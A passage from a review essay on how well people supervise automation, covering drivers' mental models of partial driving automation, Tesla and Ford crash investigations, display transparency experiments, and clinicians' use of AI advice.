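For *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test of this in the University of Iowa's driving simulator, which surrounds a complete Toyota Camry cab with a 360-degree display. They first asked 231 people four multiple-choice questions about adaptive cruise control. Only 11 answered all four correctly, although many of them had probably never used the system. People with three or four correct answers could join the "strong" group, and those with none or one could join the "weak" group.

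The researchers then widened the gap in understanding between the groups by teaching the weak group only how to switch the cruise control on, set the speed and switch it off. The strong group also saw diagrams of what the system does in various situations and where it fails. During a 20-minute practice drive, a researcher answered the strong group's questions in detail but gave the weak group only basic instructions.

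In a test after the practice drive, the strong group's 39 members averaged 92% on questions about the system's limits, and the weak group's 39 averaged 47%. Most of these questions appear to have been true-or-false, so the weak group did little better than it would have by guessing. Even so, 36 of its members said at the end that they now knew more about the functions and limits of cruise control. They had learned some of the functions, but evidently few of the limits.

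Everyone then drove for about 40 minutes on a simulated highway. In the main events, a vehicle ahead either moved left and revealed an obstacle or drifted towards the shoulder. Other cars in the left lane made it hard to swerve.

| What was ahead | Did the cruise control respond? | Who switched it off more often? | Collisions, strong group | Collisions, weak group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow motorcycle | No, it sped up | Strong group | 2 | 5 |
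| Work zone | No | Little difference, since nearly everyone did | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle near the edge of the lane | No, it sped up | Little difference | 1 | 0 |
| Slow car | Yes, it began to slow down | Strong group | Not reported | Not reported |

Knowledge seems to have mattered most with the motorcycle. A driver who sees a work zone has an obvious reason to slow down, whatever he thinks of his cruise control. He may expect the cruise control to follow a motorcycle, because it is a vehicle travelling in his lane, but the strong group had learned that it might not.

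Among drivers who switched off the cruise control in the three events where it did not respond, the strong group generally did so sooner, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The weak group also came closer to the obstacles, and that difference was significant (p = 0.04). There were only eight collisions, too few to compare the groups. Gaspar and colleagues found that people with higher test scores tended to switch off sooner in each of these events. The correlations were between 0.31 and 0.36 in size, so test scores accounted for only about 10% to 13% of the variation in response times.

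The strong group also intervened more often when the cruise control was already responding. As the car approached the slow vehicle, 9 people in the strong group left the cruise control on, compared with 16 in the weak group. The cruise control could have slowed the car by itself, but the driver would have approached at an uncomfortable speed without knowing whether it would succeed. Braking may have been unnecessary, but it did little harm compared with the collision it guarded against. Better-informed people also intervened more in the life-support experiment.

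Gaspar and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. Before the study, 18 people in the strong group and 3 in the weak group had driven a car with adaptive cruise control. The strong group may have reacted sooner because of the lesson, because of this experience, or because people who answer questions about cruise control correctly are also more careful drivers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly choose who learns the system's limits among people with the same initial knowledge.

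### One car called "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist"

A product's name can shape what drivers believe about it before they use it. In a survey reported in AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), 40% of Americans expected partly automated systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. That figure doesn't measure the names' effect, because some people might expect the same of a system with a plainer name.

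Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, gave people different information about the same car. The 90 participants received a brief introduction to a partial automation system before driving the car, according to The Roanoke Star's *New Research Indicates Marketing of Driver Assist Technologies May Be Misleading* (2020). Half were told that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training that stressed its capabilities and convenience, while the other half were told that it was called "DriveAssist" and received more cautious training.

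According to Global Fleet Management's *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities to users, AAA finds*, 45% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone while driving, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group. Each group had 45 people, so these percentages represent about 20 and 6 people.

The name and the training changed together, so a carmaker could not conclude that renaming its system alone would have the same effect. A cautious name might do little if the salesperson still praised the car for driving itself. The participants also only said how comfortable they would feel using a phone, and some might never do it.

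Regular users have far more experience, but many still treat their cars as more capable than they are. The NTSB cites a survey of people who owned partly automated cars from three manufacturers, conducted by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable doing this reported doing more things unrelated to driving while the system was on. Owners of all three makes thought such activities were safer with the automation on than when driving manually.

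The survey can't separate the effect of a system's name from that of the car, since the three systems also behave differently and attract different buyers. A car's behaviour may affect its driver as much as anything the driver reads. According to research the NTSB cites, drivers did more unrelated tasks with a later generation of one maker's system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with the earlier one. Drivers stayed more engaged when the car shared the steering with them and kept to the centre of the lane less precisely. A driver may infer from smooth steering that the car also detects obstacles well, although following clear lane markings is a different task from recognising a stopped car.

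### Williston: 25 seconds of steering in 37 minutes

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot monitored the driver's engagement by measuring the force he applied to the steering wheel. The NTSB found that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected such force for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time.

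The driver may have been watching the road for more of the trip than this suggests, because he could look ahead with his hands in his lap. But anyone who barely steers for half an hour is relying on the car to stay in its lane, and each minute without a problem gives him more reason to think he can rely on it.

After investigating the crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. With such a restriction, drivers do not have to remember which roads are suitable. Ford was not one of the six because it did not yet make partial automation, but it later restricted BlueCruise's hands-free mode to certain highways with entry and exit ramps. The hands-required mode still works on most roads with suitable lane markings.

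### Key Largo: a foot on the accelerator

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the far side of the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

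McGee had Autopilot on but had pressed the accelerator, raising the car's speed to 62 mph. According to a pretrial order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), pressing the accelerator temporarily overrode the cruise control's speed setting but left some Autopilot features working. Tesla and the victims' side disagreed about which ones, in particular whether Autopilot could still control the car's speed and whether automatic emergency braking was still on.

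McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, according to a Reuters report (Stempel, 2025). If pressing the accelerator switched off the automatic braking, he had disabled the function he was relying on. To predict this, he needed to know how the accelerator affected braking as well as speed. Six years after the crash, the two sides still disagreed about that effect, so a driver could hardly have worked it out while driving, although each side also had a legal interest in its answer.

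Even working automatic braking might not have responded to the parked SUV. The victims' side argued that the Model S was defective partly because it lacked automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. McGee's expectation may therefore have been wrong for two reasons, and he could not have discovered either on a normal drive home. Knowing either would have helped only if it had persuaded him to leave the phone on the floor or slow down before looking for it, because once he was bending down, he could not see that he needed to take over.

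In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla said a pretrial agreement capped the total at $172 million, but the victims' side interpreted it differently, according to Michigan Public (2025). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and two business advocacy groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting it that July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

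Much of the dispute is about what drivers can be expected to know. Before the trial, Bloom allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because owners might struggle to find the risks of Autopilot in a manual they read on the car's touchscreen. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups reply that the need to watch the road was well known in 2019 and that manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers. They also argue that nobody who was steering and accelerating would have expected the car to take back control.

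McGee's testimony contradicts that last claim, at least for one driver. But both sides could be right about the rest. A driver may know that he is responsible for watching the road and still believe that the car will brake if he looks away for a moment. Reminding him of his responsibility does not correct the second belief. To correct it, the manual would have to list which obstacles the car ignores and describe what happens to the brakes when he presses the accelerator.

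The victims' side asked for changes that would make the driver's knowledge less important. They said the car should have braked for hazards outside the lane, prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road, and used a camera to check that he was watching the road. The business groups object that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road would have made the car more likely to brake for hazards that were not there. Ford gave a similar reason for its 65 mph rule.

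### Knowing the car without knowing the rule

The NTSB states that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in the two Ford crashes or in any of its earlier investigations of partial automation, though the evidence about the Ford drivers is weaker than this suggests. If the NTSB is right, teaching these drivers more about the system would have done little to prevent the crashes.

The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. He declined an NTSB interview through his lawyer, but he showed some knowledge of BlueCruise when he talked to Ford after the crash, and he clearly knew how to use it. The NTSB's account doesn't establish that he knew the 65 mph rule, which was missing from the manual. After so many miles of ordinary driving, he could easily have come to believe, wrongly, that his car slows for whatever is ahead.

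The NTSB knew even less about the Philadelphia driver. It did not interview her, and it found no evidence of how familiar she was with BlueCruise. It infers that she held her phone where she did to avoid the distraction warnings. If that is right, she understood the monitoring system well enough to defeat it, and that knowledge made the car less safe. But people also hold phones in front of them for other reasons, so this is a guess about her motive.

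Neither gap undermines the NTSB's finding that both drivers had disengaged from driving. But what drivers believe about the car can affect whether they look at the road. According to the NTSB, drivers revise their mental models as they use the car and learn to trust it in easy conditions, such as a straight road with little traffic. The San Antonio driver was on such a road. Looking at the road is not always enough, since some drivers in a test-track study saw the hazard and still expected the car to deal with it.

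### What regulators are changing

The NTSB doubts that warnings can keep drivers engaged, and it concluded that expecting drivers to consider the system's limits when choosing a speed is not an effective safety strategy. Ford's hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph, far above the speeds at which the emergency braking is reliable. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, limit speeding more strictly, and detect repeated short distractions as well as single long ones. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, because none exist. WardsAuto notes that NHTSA's defect investigators have also been examining BlueCruise.

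In many other countries, partial automation comes under UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance systems, which took effect in 2024. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn drivers who are not. Since 2024, the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP has also tested how adaptive cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. A new US standard for automatic emergency braking covers situations like the two Ford crashes.

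These changes should make the cars safer, but drivers will have to cope with more variety while old and new cars share the roads. Someone who trades a 2022 Ford for a car that brakes for stationary vehicles at motorway speed can safely forget the old rule, but will need it again when renting an older car. The NTSB is especially worried about false expectations in rental cars, whose drivers have had no time to learn what the system does.

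Regulators have also acted on marketing. Tesla faced a possible halt to its California sales over how it had marketed Autopilot, but avoided it, according to Claims Journal. The AutonoDrive experiment gives regulators a reason to look at the whole sales message, since a new name alone may not change what drivers expect.

### When the person who intervenes is not in the car

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over. If the software cannot determine how to proceed, for example at a blocked street, it can send a request for help to a remote worker. In Waymo's service, the worker answers a question or suggests a path, and the software continues driving. By contrast, a person behind the wheel, such as the test driver in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, can brake directly.

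Remote workers therefore need a different mental model from drivers, who have to predict what the car will do if they do nothing. A remote worker has to predict how the car will use her answer. If she tells it that a lane is open, for example, she needs to know whether it will still stop for a pedestrian who steps into that lane. She also has to judge the scene through the car's cameras, often after the difficulty has begun. We can learn little about this job from the experiments on cruise control, because their participants could see the road directly and brake for themselves.

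## Does showing or explaining the system's reasoning lead to better interventions?

A remote worker who helps a driverless taxi can judge the situation only from what her screen shows. Pilots, nurses and drivers also need good displays, because people forget rules that they learned in advance but rarely use. Suppose a car on adaptive cruise control is doing 70 mph, and a broken-down car is 200 metres ahead. The dashboard could show the driver four kinds of information:

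- State: the cruise control is on, set to 70 mph, and following no vehicle.
- Reasons: the sensors have detected an object, but the software disregards it because it has never moved.
- Forecast: the car will hold its speed and reach the object in about six seconds.
- Uncertainty: the software puts the chance that the object is a vehicle at 60%.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common scheme that sorts the information a system shows its operator into three levels: goals and proposed actions, then reasoning, then forecasts and their uncertainty. An experiment that adds the whole third level therefore can't separate the effect of showing forecasts from the effect of showing their uncertainty.

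A driver with such a display intervenes better only if she leaves the automation alone when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with members of the public and cadets at the US military academy, sorts people's responses to a computer's advice in this way:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
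| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Automation bias is a form of over-reliance, and algorithm aversion is a form of under-reliance. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and cadets did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected right advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. A display that only made people more trusting would have led them to reject less right advice but follow more wrong advice.

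Researchers often combine two rates to measure this. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that a person accepts, and *R* the share of wrong ones that she rejects. Signal detection theory gives

*d′ = z(H) + z(R)* and *c = [z(R) − z(H)] / 2*

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that she distinguishes right from wrong recommendations better, and a negative *c* means that she leans towards accepting them. But *d′* can rise because *H* rises while *R* stays the same. "More accurate use of automation" may therefore mean fewer needless overrides and no more necessary ones.

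### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have found roughly this. In their experiments, students choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, allowing for conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommends a vehicle, but it sometimes picks the wrong one because it has missed a condition or miscalculated its effect. At the highest level of transparency, bar charts show how the software reached each score, so students can tell that it missed a condition when the symbol for that condition is absent.

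*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing software's scores and calculations helps people make the right choice, both with and without a recommendation. One group of students got no extra information, another saw the software's final scores, and a third also saw the calculation. Each of the 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations, of which 82.5% were right, and 60 without. With recommendations, students who had extra information chose the correct vehicle 91% of the time, significantly more often than those who didn't. The extra information made no significant difference when there were no recommendations.

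Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information improved choices only alongside a recommendation. Their data do not quite establish this, because the test of whether recommendations changed the effect of the information was not significant. There was also a small sign that recommendations made students less careful, as they correctly judged whether the software's information was accurate 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one.

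| | No extra information | Final scores | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Students needed less time and effort with the fullest display than with the one that showed only the final scores. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the fullest display's simple symbols. Another reason may be that students who see only a final score have to redo the sum to check it.

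An earlier experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), shows where the gain in accuracy comes from. In it, 131 students each completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with the full one. The software was right 75% of the time.

| | Basic display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
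| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

In 100 missions, students with the basic display would reject about 10.5 correct recommendations and accept 7 wrong ones. With the full display, they would make about 6.75 errors of each kind. Total errors fall by 23%, almost entirely because students reject fewer correct recommendations. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, total harm falls by only about 8%. The benefit would be small for a nurse or a driver, for whom missing a failure may be far more harmful than checking needlessly.

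The software's recommendations were of limited use. In practice missions without advice, the same students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time. With advice and the basic display, they were faster but no more accurate.

Tatasciore and colleagues also showed about half the students a label for the software's confidence in each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the recommendation had a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. These students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident", but only 64% of those labelled "highly confident". They also rejected more right recommendations when the label was "somewhat confident". The labels changed how readily students accepted a recommendation but not how well they distinguished right from wrong ones, and overall these students did no better than those who never saw the labels.

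Other experiments on the same kind of task had mixed results. In one that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, participants knew in advance how reliable the software was. A fuller display helped them reject wrong recommendations from less reliable software, but not from highly reliable software, perhaps because they saw little reason to look closely. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations and were worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

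### Nuclear operators and separate displays

Transparency usually helps in experiments. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and greater dependence on transparent automation. Greater dependence is good if the automation is usually right, but a pooled accuracy score can hide people's failure to catch its rare errors.

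van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found an overall trend in favour of transparency. At least one study found that people both accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones, so the pattern in the Australian results is not universal. Workload rose in only two studies. But in six of the 17, participants only watched the automation and never had to step in, so those studies cannot show whether transparency improves interventions. Twelve used students or other people without expertise in the job.

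Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments, which van de Merwe and colleagues include, are an exception. Their participants were licensed nuclear control-room operators working in a simulated plant. In two experiments, the new design showed automatic activity next to the symbol for the relevant component and provided more detailed displays and messages. Operators responded faster to faults, detected more deviations and found the work less complex. When spoken messages gave the reason for an equipment failure as well as the failure itself, operators also rated their awareness of the situation more highly, though such ratings may partly measure confidence.

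In the third experiment, automation carried out a cold start of the entire plant. Separate displays showed which step the automation was on, what it had done and what it would do next. Operators with these displays were no better at achieving their goals than operators who had to infer the automation's progress from the state of the plant. They also detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often.

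One explanation is that operators looked at the displays about the automation instead of those about the plant. However, the third experiment differed from the others in both how much the automation did and where the information appeared, so it cannot show which mattered. Still, a complete and accurate account of the automation's activity did not make these experienced operators better supervisors.

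### A warning display that taught drivers but did not improve their steering in bends

Drivers face a similar conflict between looking at a display and looking at the road. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) had 40 people aged 39 to 65 use simulated partial driving automation in three weekly sessions. The automatic steering stopped working in sharp bends, in fog and where lane markings had worn away. Half the drivers had an ordinary dashboard. The others also saw a coloured cloud that grew as the automation approached a limit, with messages such as "Sharp bend, reduce speed to 85 km/h". When the automatic steering stopped, they heard a sound and felt the wheel vibrate.

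The drivers then rated statements about the system, and Monsaingeon and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy. Drivers with the richer display averaged 6.2 on whether the automation works in any bend, and those with the ordinary dashboard averaged 4.3, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. But the richer display did not lead to better takeovers in bends. In the final session, drivers who had it were on average 0.64 metres from the centre of the lane after the system stopped steering, compared with 0.65 metres for the other group. Both groups had improved with practice.

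The results were reversed in fog. Drivers with the richer display stayed closer to the centre, about 0.3 metres from it compared with 0.43 for the other drivers, but did not know significantly more about the automation's limits there. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers learned from the text and icons but steered in response to the coloured cloud, which they could see without looking directly at it. The fog message appeared for only about three seconds, compared with 20 in the bends, so drivers had little time to read it.

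This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the display taught drivers anything is fairly weak. The two groups differed significantly on only two of the 12 relevant questionnaire statements. The study also measured how well people steered once the automation had stopped, not whether they would recognise for themselves that they should take over, as the driver approaching a broken-down car must. The richer display also increased drivers' workload and raised their trust more over the three weeks, although it improved their steering only in fog.

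### When there are no rules to learn

A driver could in principle learn every rule that the simulated steering followed. Machine-learning software, by contrast, derives its own method of turning inputs into outputs from many examples. A large neural network has too many numerical settings for anyone to memorise, and they do not amount to a short list of rules.

*Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) argues that older decision-support software was easier to understand because its rules encoded what people in the field already knew. That was not always true of cockpit automation, since expert pilots did not know which altimeter controlled their thrust. But Boeing could have written the rule they were missing in one sentence, whereas nobody can do that for a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis.

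Users can instead learn when the system tends to be wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines such a mental model as a function

*m: x → {T, F}*

For each case, the user must decide whether to trust the system. A doctor might learn, for example, that a program reads most chest X-rays well but often fails when the patient has a pacemaker. She can use this knowledge without knowing why the program fails. Researchers call the line between a system's successes and its failures its error boundary. According to Holstein and Satzger, Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that people who accurately understood this boundary overrode the system more appropriately, and that their joint performance with the system improved significantly. The same skill is needed to recognise situation B, the rare kind of case that the automation sometimes got wrong in the earlier worked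 example.

People learn a system's error boundary mainly by using the system and finding out when it was wrong. The students choosing vehicles got this feedback after every mission. A doctor who follows a recommended drug dose may never find out whether another dose would have worked better. Some errors may also follow no pattern that a person could notice.

An update can make a good mental model wrong. Suppose a program errs in 5% of cases, all involving pacemakers, and a doctor always catches these errors. A new version errs in only 3% of cases, but all of them involve patients with scarred lungs. If she still checks only the pacemaker cases, she will miss every error. The program has improved, but the share of cases with an uncaught error has risen from zero to 3%.

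### Explanations for clinicians

Designers also try to explain individual outputs. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* describes an explanation as a simplified account of how a model's inputs affect its prediction. The explanation may score each input's contribution, so a doctor might see that a patient's blood pressure raised the predicted risk more than his age did. In *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) distinguish such local explanations, which cover one prediction, from global ones, which cover the whole model. They argue that an explanation must suit its audience and purpose. Every term in a regression equation with 1,000 inputs is visible, but hardly anyone could use the equation to check a prediction.

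Clinicians say they want to understand these systems. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive-care doctors and nurses, and concluded that how clinicians should work with AI depends on whether they can interpret, predict and control it. The study collected opinions about what clinicians need and did not test whether explanations improved their decisions.

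Wrong advice occasionally persuades clinicians even when it comes without an explanation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent but seemed to make them larger. An explanation that made the advice more convincing, without helping the experts see when it was wrong, could lead to more corrections but also more new errors.

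Trials of explanations with clinicians need to measure whether decisions improve. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses using 40 patients' records, with no AI, with a recommended dose, or with a recommended dose and an explanation. The researchers compared these choices with an expert panel's. The first analysis of accuracy showed a slight improvement that was not statistically significant, but with only eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

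Intensive-care prescribing is harder to score because there is often no agreed correct dose. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* makes this point about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. The study used AI Clinician, a system that recommends this treatment. An explanation that moves a doctor's prescription closer to the AI's would not necessarily leave the patient better off.

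*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used a design that partly avoids this problem. Physicians examined six simulated sepsis patients and prescribed treatment for the next hour. They were shown AI recommendations that the researchers had classified as safe or unsafe. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of these classifications. Researchers can use such cases to test whether explanations help physicians reject unsafe recommendations without also rejecting safe ones.

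Interviews suggest that a plausible explanation could mislead clinicians when the system is wrong. A senior doctor said in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink." This is sensible if wrong recommendations tend to come with implausible explanations, but a model can list plausible causes for a wrong prediction, and the doctor may then abandon a correct judgement. A senior nurse in the same study thought that junior staff needed explanations more, but they may also be less able to recognise a bad one.

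How often people accept wrong advice depends on who they are and what is at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. Studies that did find bias in similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Experts may therefore resist wrong advice better than laboratory results suggest, although the pathology experiment shows that they sometimes accept it too.

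### Making advice cheaper to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that the harmful ones only make advice more persuasive, whereas a good one makes it cheaper to check. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *r* the chance that checking reveals the error, *L* the loss it prevents and *k* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

*qrL > k*

An explanation can help by reducing *k* or increasing *r*. If a program marks the cells it counted as tumour cells, a pathologist can look at them and check whether it was right. If a different program only lists how much each blood test contributed to a risk score, a doctor has little to check the list against and may have to assess the patient from scratch.

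The experiments with uncrewed vehicles only partly support this reply. Students could spot some errors from a missing symbol on a chart, and the full display saved them time, but it hardly increased the number of wrong recommendations they caught. Making checking easier doesn't help if people see little reason to check. Students who knew their software was less reliable did use a fuller display to reject more of its errors, which fits the formula, because a higher *q* makes checking more worthwhile.

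In an operating theatre, reading even a short explanation can take significant attention away from the patient. Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cognitive Transaction* that findings from radiology or outpatient care do not apply directly to anaesthesia, where consequences can unfold in seconds. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, favours showing explanations when they are needed, for example when the AI's confidence is low or the risk is high, rather than constantly.

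Showing an explanation only when the software is unsure should direct people's attention to the cases most likely to be wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues tested a related idea by combining confidence labels with the full display, and found that the display was no more helpful when the software was less confident. Because their display was always visible, they did not test whether an explanation that appears only in doubtful cases would prompt people to look more carefully.

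## Why do operators who understand the system sometimes fail to intervene?

Operators can learn the right rule, see it on a good display, and still fail to intervene. Teaching and explanation improve their understanding of the system, but they also have to be looking at the right moment, know how to take over, and have time to do it. An experiment at Volvo suggests that teaching may not even change what operators expect the automation to do.

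### Watching the car hit the obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation supervised a car that drove itself around a test track behind another car. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or a dummy car. Drivers could see the obstacle briefly from a bend about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until about three seconds before impact.

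| What drivers learned beforehand | Reminders during the drive | Did the car brake for the obstacle? | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should supervise a car designed to drive the whole route | None | Yes | 0 of 30 |
| A two-page manual described their responsibility and the car's limits | To watch the road | No | 5 of 16 |
| A half-hour class explained that the car does not detect objects on the road | To watch the road | No | 7 of 30 |
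| The same class | To watch the road and hold the wheel | No | 9 of 30 |

Of the 76 drivers whose cars did not brake, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the videos and found that all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. A third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no earlier than the others.

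### Had the lesson become an expectation?

Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. So these drivers' mental models were still wrong, even though some of them might well have answered a quiz about the car's limits correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that instruction can fail to change drivers' expectations than that drivers with correct expectations fail to intervene.

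The drivers' explanations suggest why the lesson did not last. Several who crashed said that the car had kept its lane and its distance well, and one pointed out that it had braked for the car in front all the time. They took smooth driving as evidence that the car would also deal with an obstacle. Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should count:

*odds after the drive = odds before the drive × (chance of a smooth drive if the car avoids obstacles / chance of a smooth drive if it does not)*

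Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver leaves the class thinking there is a 10% chance that the car would avoid a bag, or odds of 1 to 9. If he feels that a faultless half hour is ten times as likely in a car that avoids obstacles as in one that doesn't, his odds become 10 to 9, and he now thinks the car is slightly more likely than not to steer around the bag. But a car can follow a lane and a moving vehicle perfectly without being able to detect a bag, so a faultless drive is about equally likely in either car and should hardly have changed his mind. Beggiato's drivers may have made the same mistake more slowly, as they gradually became less aware of limits they had read about but never encountered.

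This explanation does not fit every crash. Of the 16 drivers who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they had to intervene, but three said they had realised early. Those three are the closest examples of drivers who understood the situation and still crashed.

All these accounts date from after the event. A driver who has just hit a dummy car may cite trust in the automation because that is the easiest way to explain why he did nothing. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. Pipkorn and colleagues treat this as an association, since crashing may also have affected drivers' trust ratings.

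The experiment also cannot show how many crashes the class prevented, because no untrained drivers faced an obstacle that the car ignored. Among drivers who encountered the rubbish bag, 31% of the 16 who had read the manual hit it, compared with 27% of the 30 who had taken the class. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Drivers might also behave differently on a real road. The participants knew they were in a study, a safety driver sat in the car, and hitting a bag would do little harm. Some of those who hit it mentioned that this was a controlled test. Waiting to see how the car would respond was more reasonable in the test than it would be on a motorway. But owners drive for months without trouble, compared with half an hour in the study, so their trust may be harder to weaken.

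### Knowing that you should look

Telling drivers to watch the road was not enough to keep all of them watching it. The 30 drivers who received no reminders had also been told to supervise, but 11 of them took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the next experiment, which combined the manual with reminders, nobody looked away for that long. Since both the instructions and the reminders had changed, the improvement may not be due to the reminders alone.

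Parasuraman and Manzey, whose account of complacency De Boer and Dekker compared with pilots' answers, reviewed research on this problem in 2010. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. An operator who knows that a system fails once in ten thousand hours, and what the failure looks like, has a reason to keep checking, but she will find nothing wrong nearly every time.

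Drivers can forget even a rule they use every day. A Tesla user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) knew that he had to move the steering wheel slightly to show that he was paying attention, but said, "There's been a few times I forgot to do the nudging." He had been listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car beeped and switched the automation off.

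Drivers can watch the road without expecting to act. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared people driving a simulator manually with people supervising hands-off partial automation. With the automation on, drivers began to brake or steer significantly later and came closer to a collision. There was little evidence that they looked at the hazards later, and the one significant difference in when they first looked was probably due to chance. They may have waited for the car to respond or needed longer to resume control.

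Expectation and attention can also affect each other. In the Volvo experiments, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, although they were looking when the obstacle appeared. They may have looked less because they already trusted the car, or they may have missed chances to notice how it behaved because they looked less. If trust came first, a lesson that changed what drivers expected would also improve their attention.

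### The skills that automation takes over

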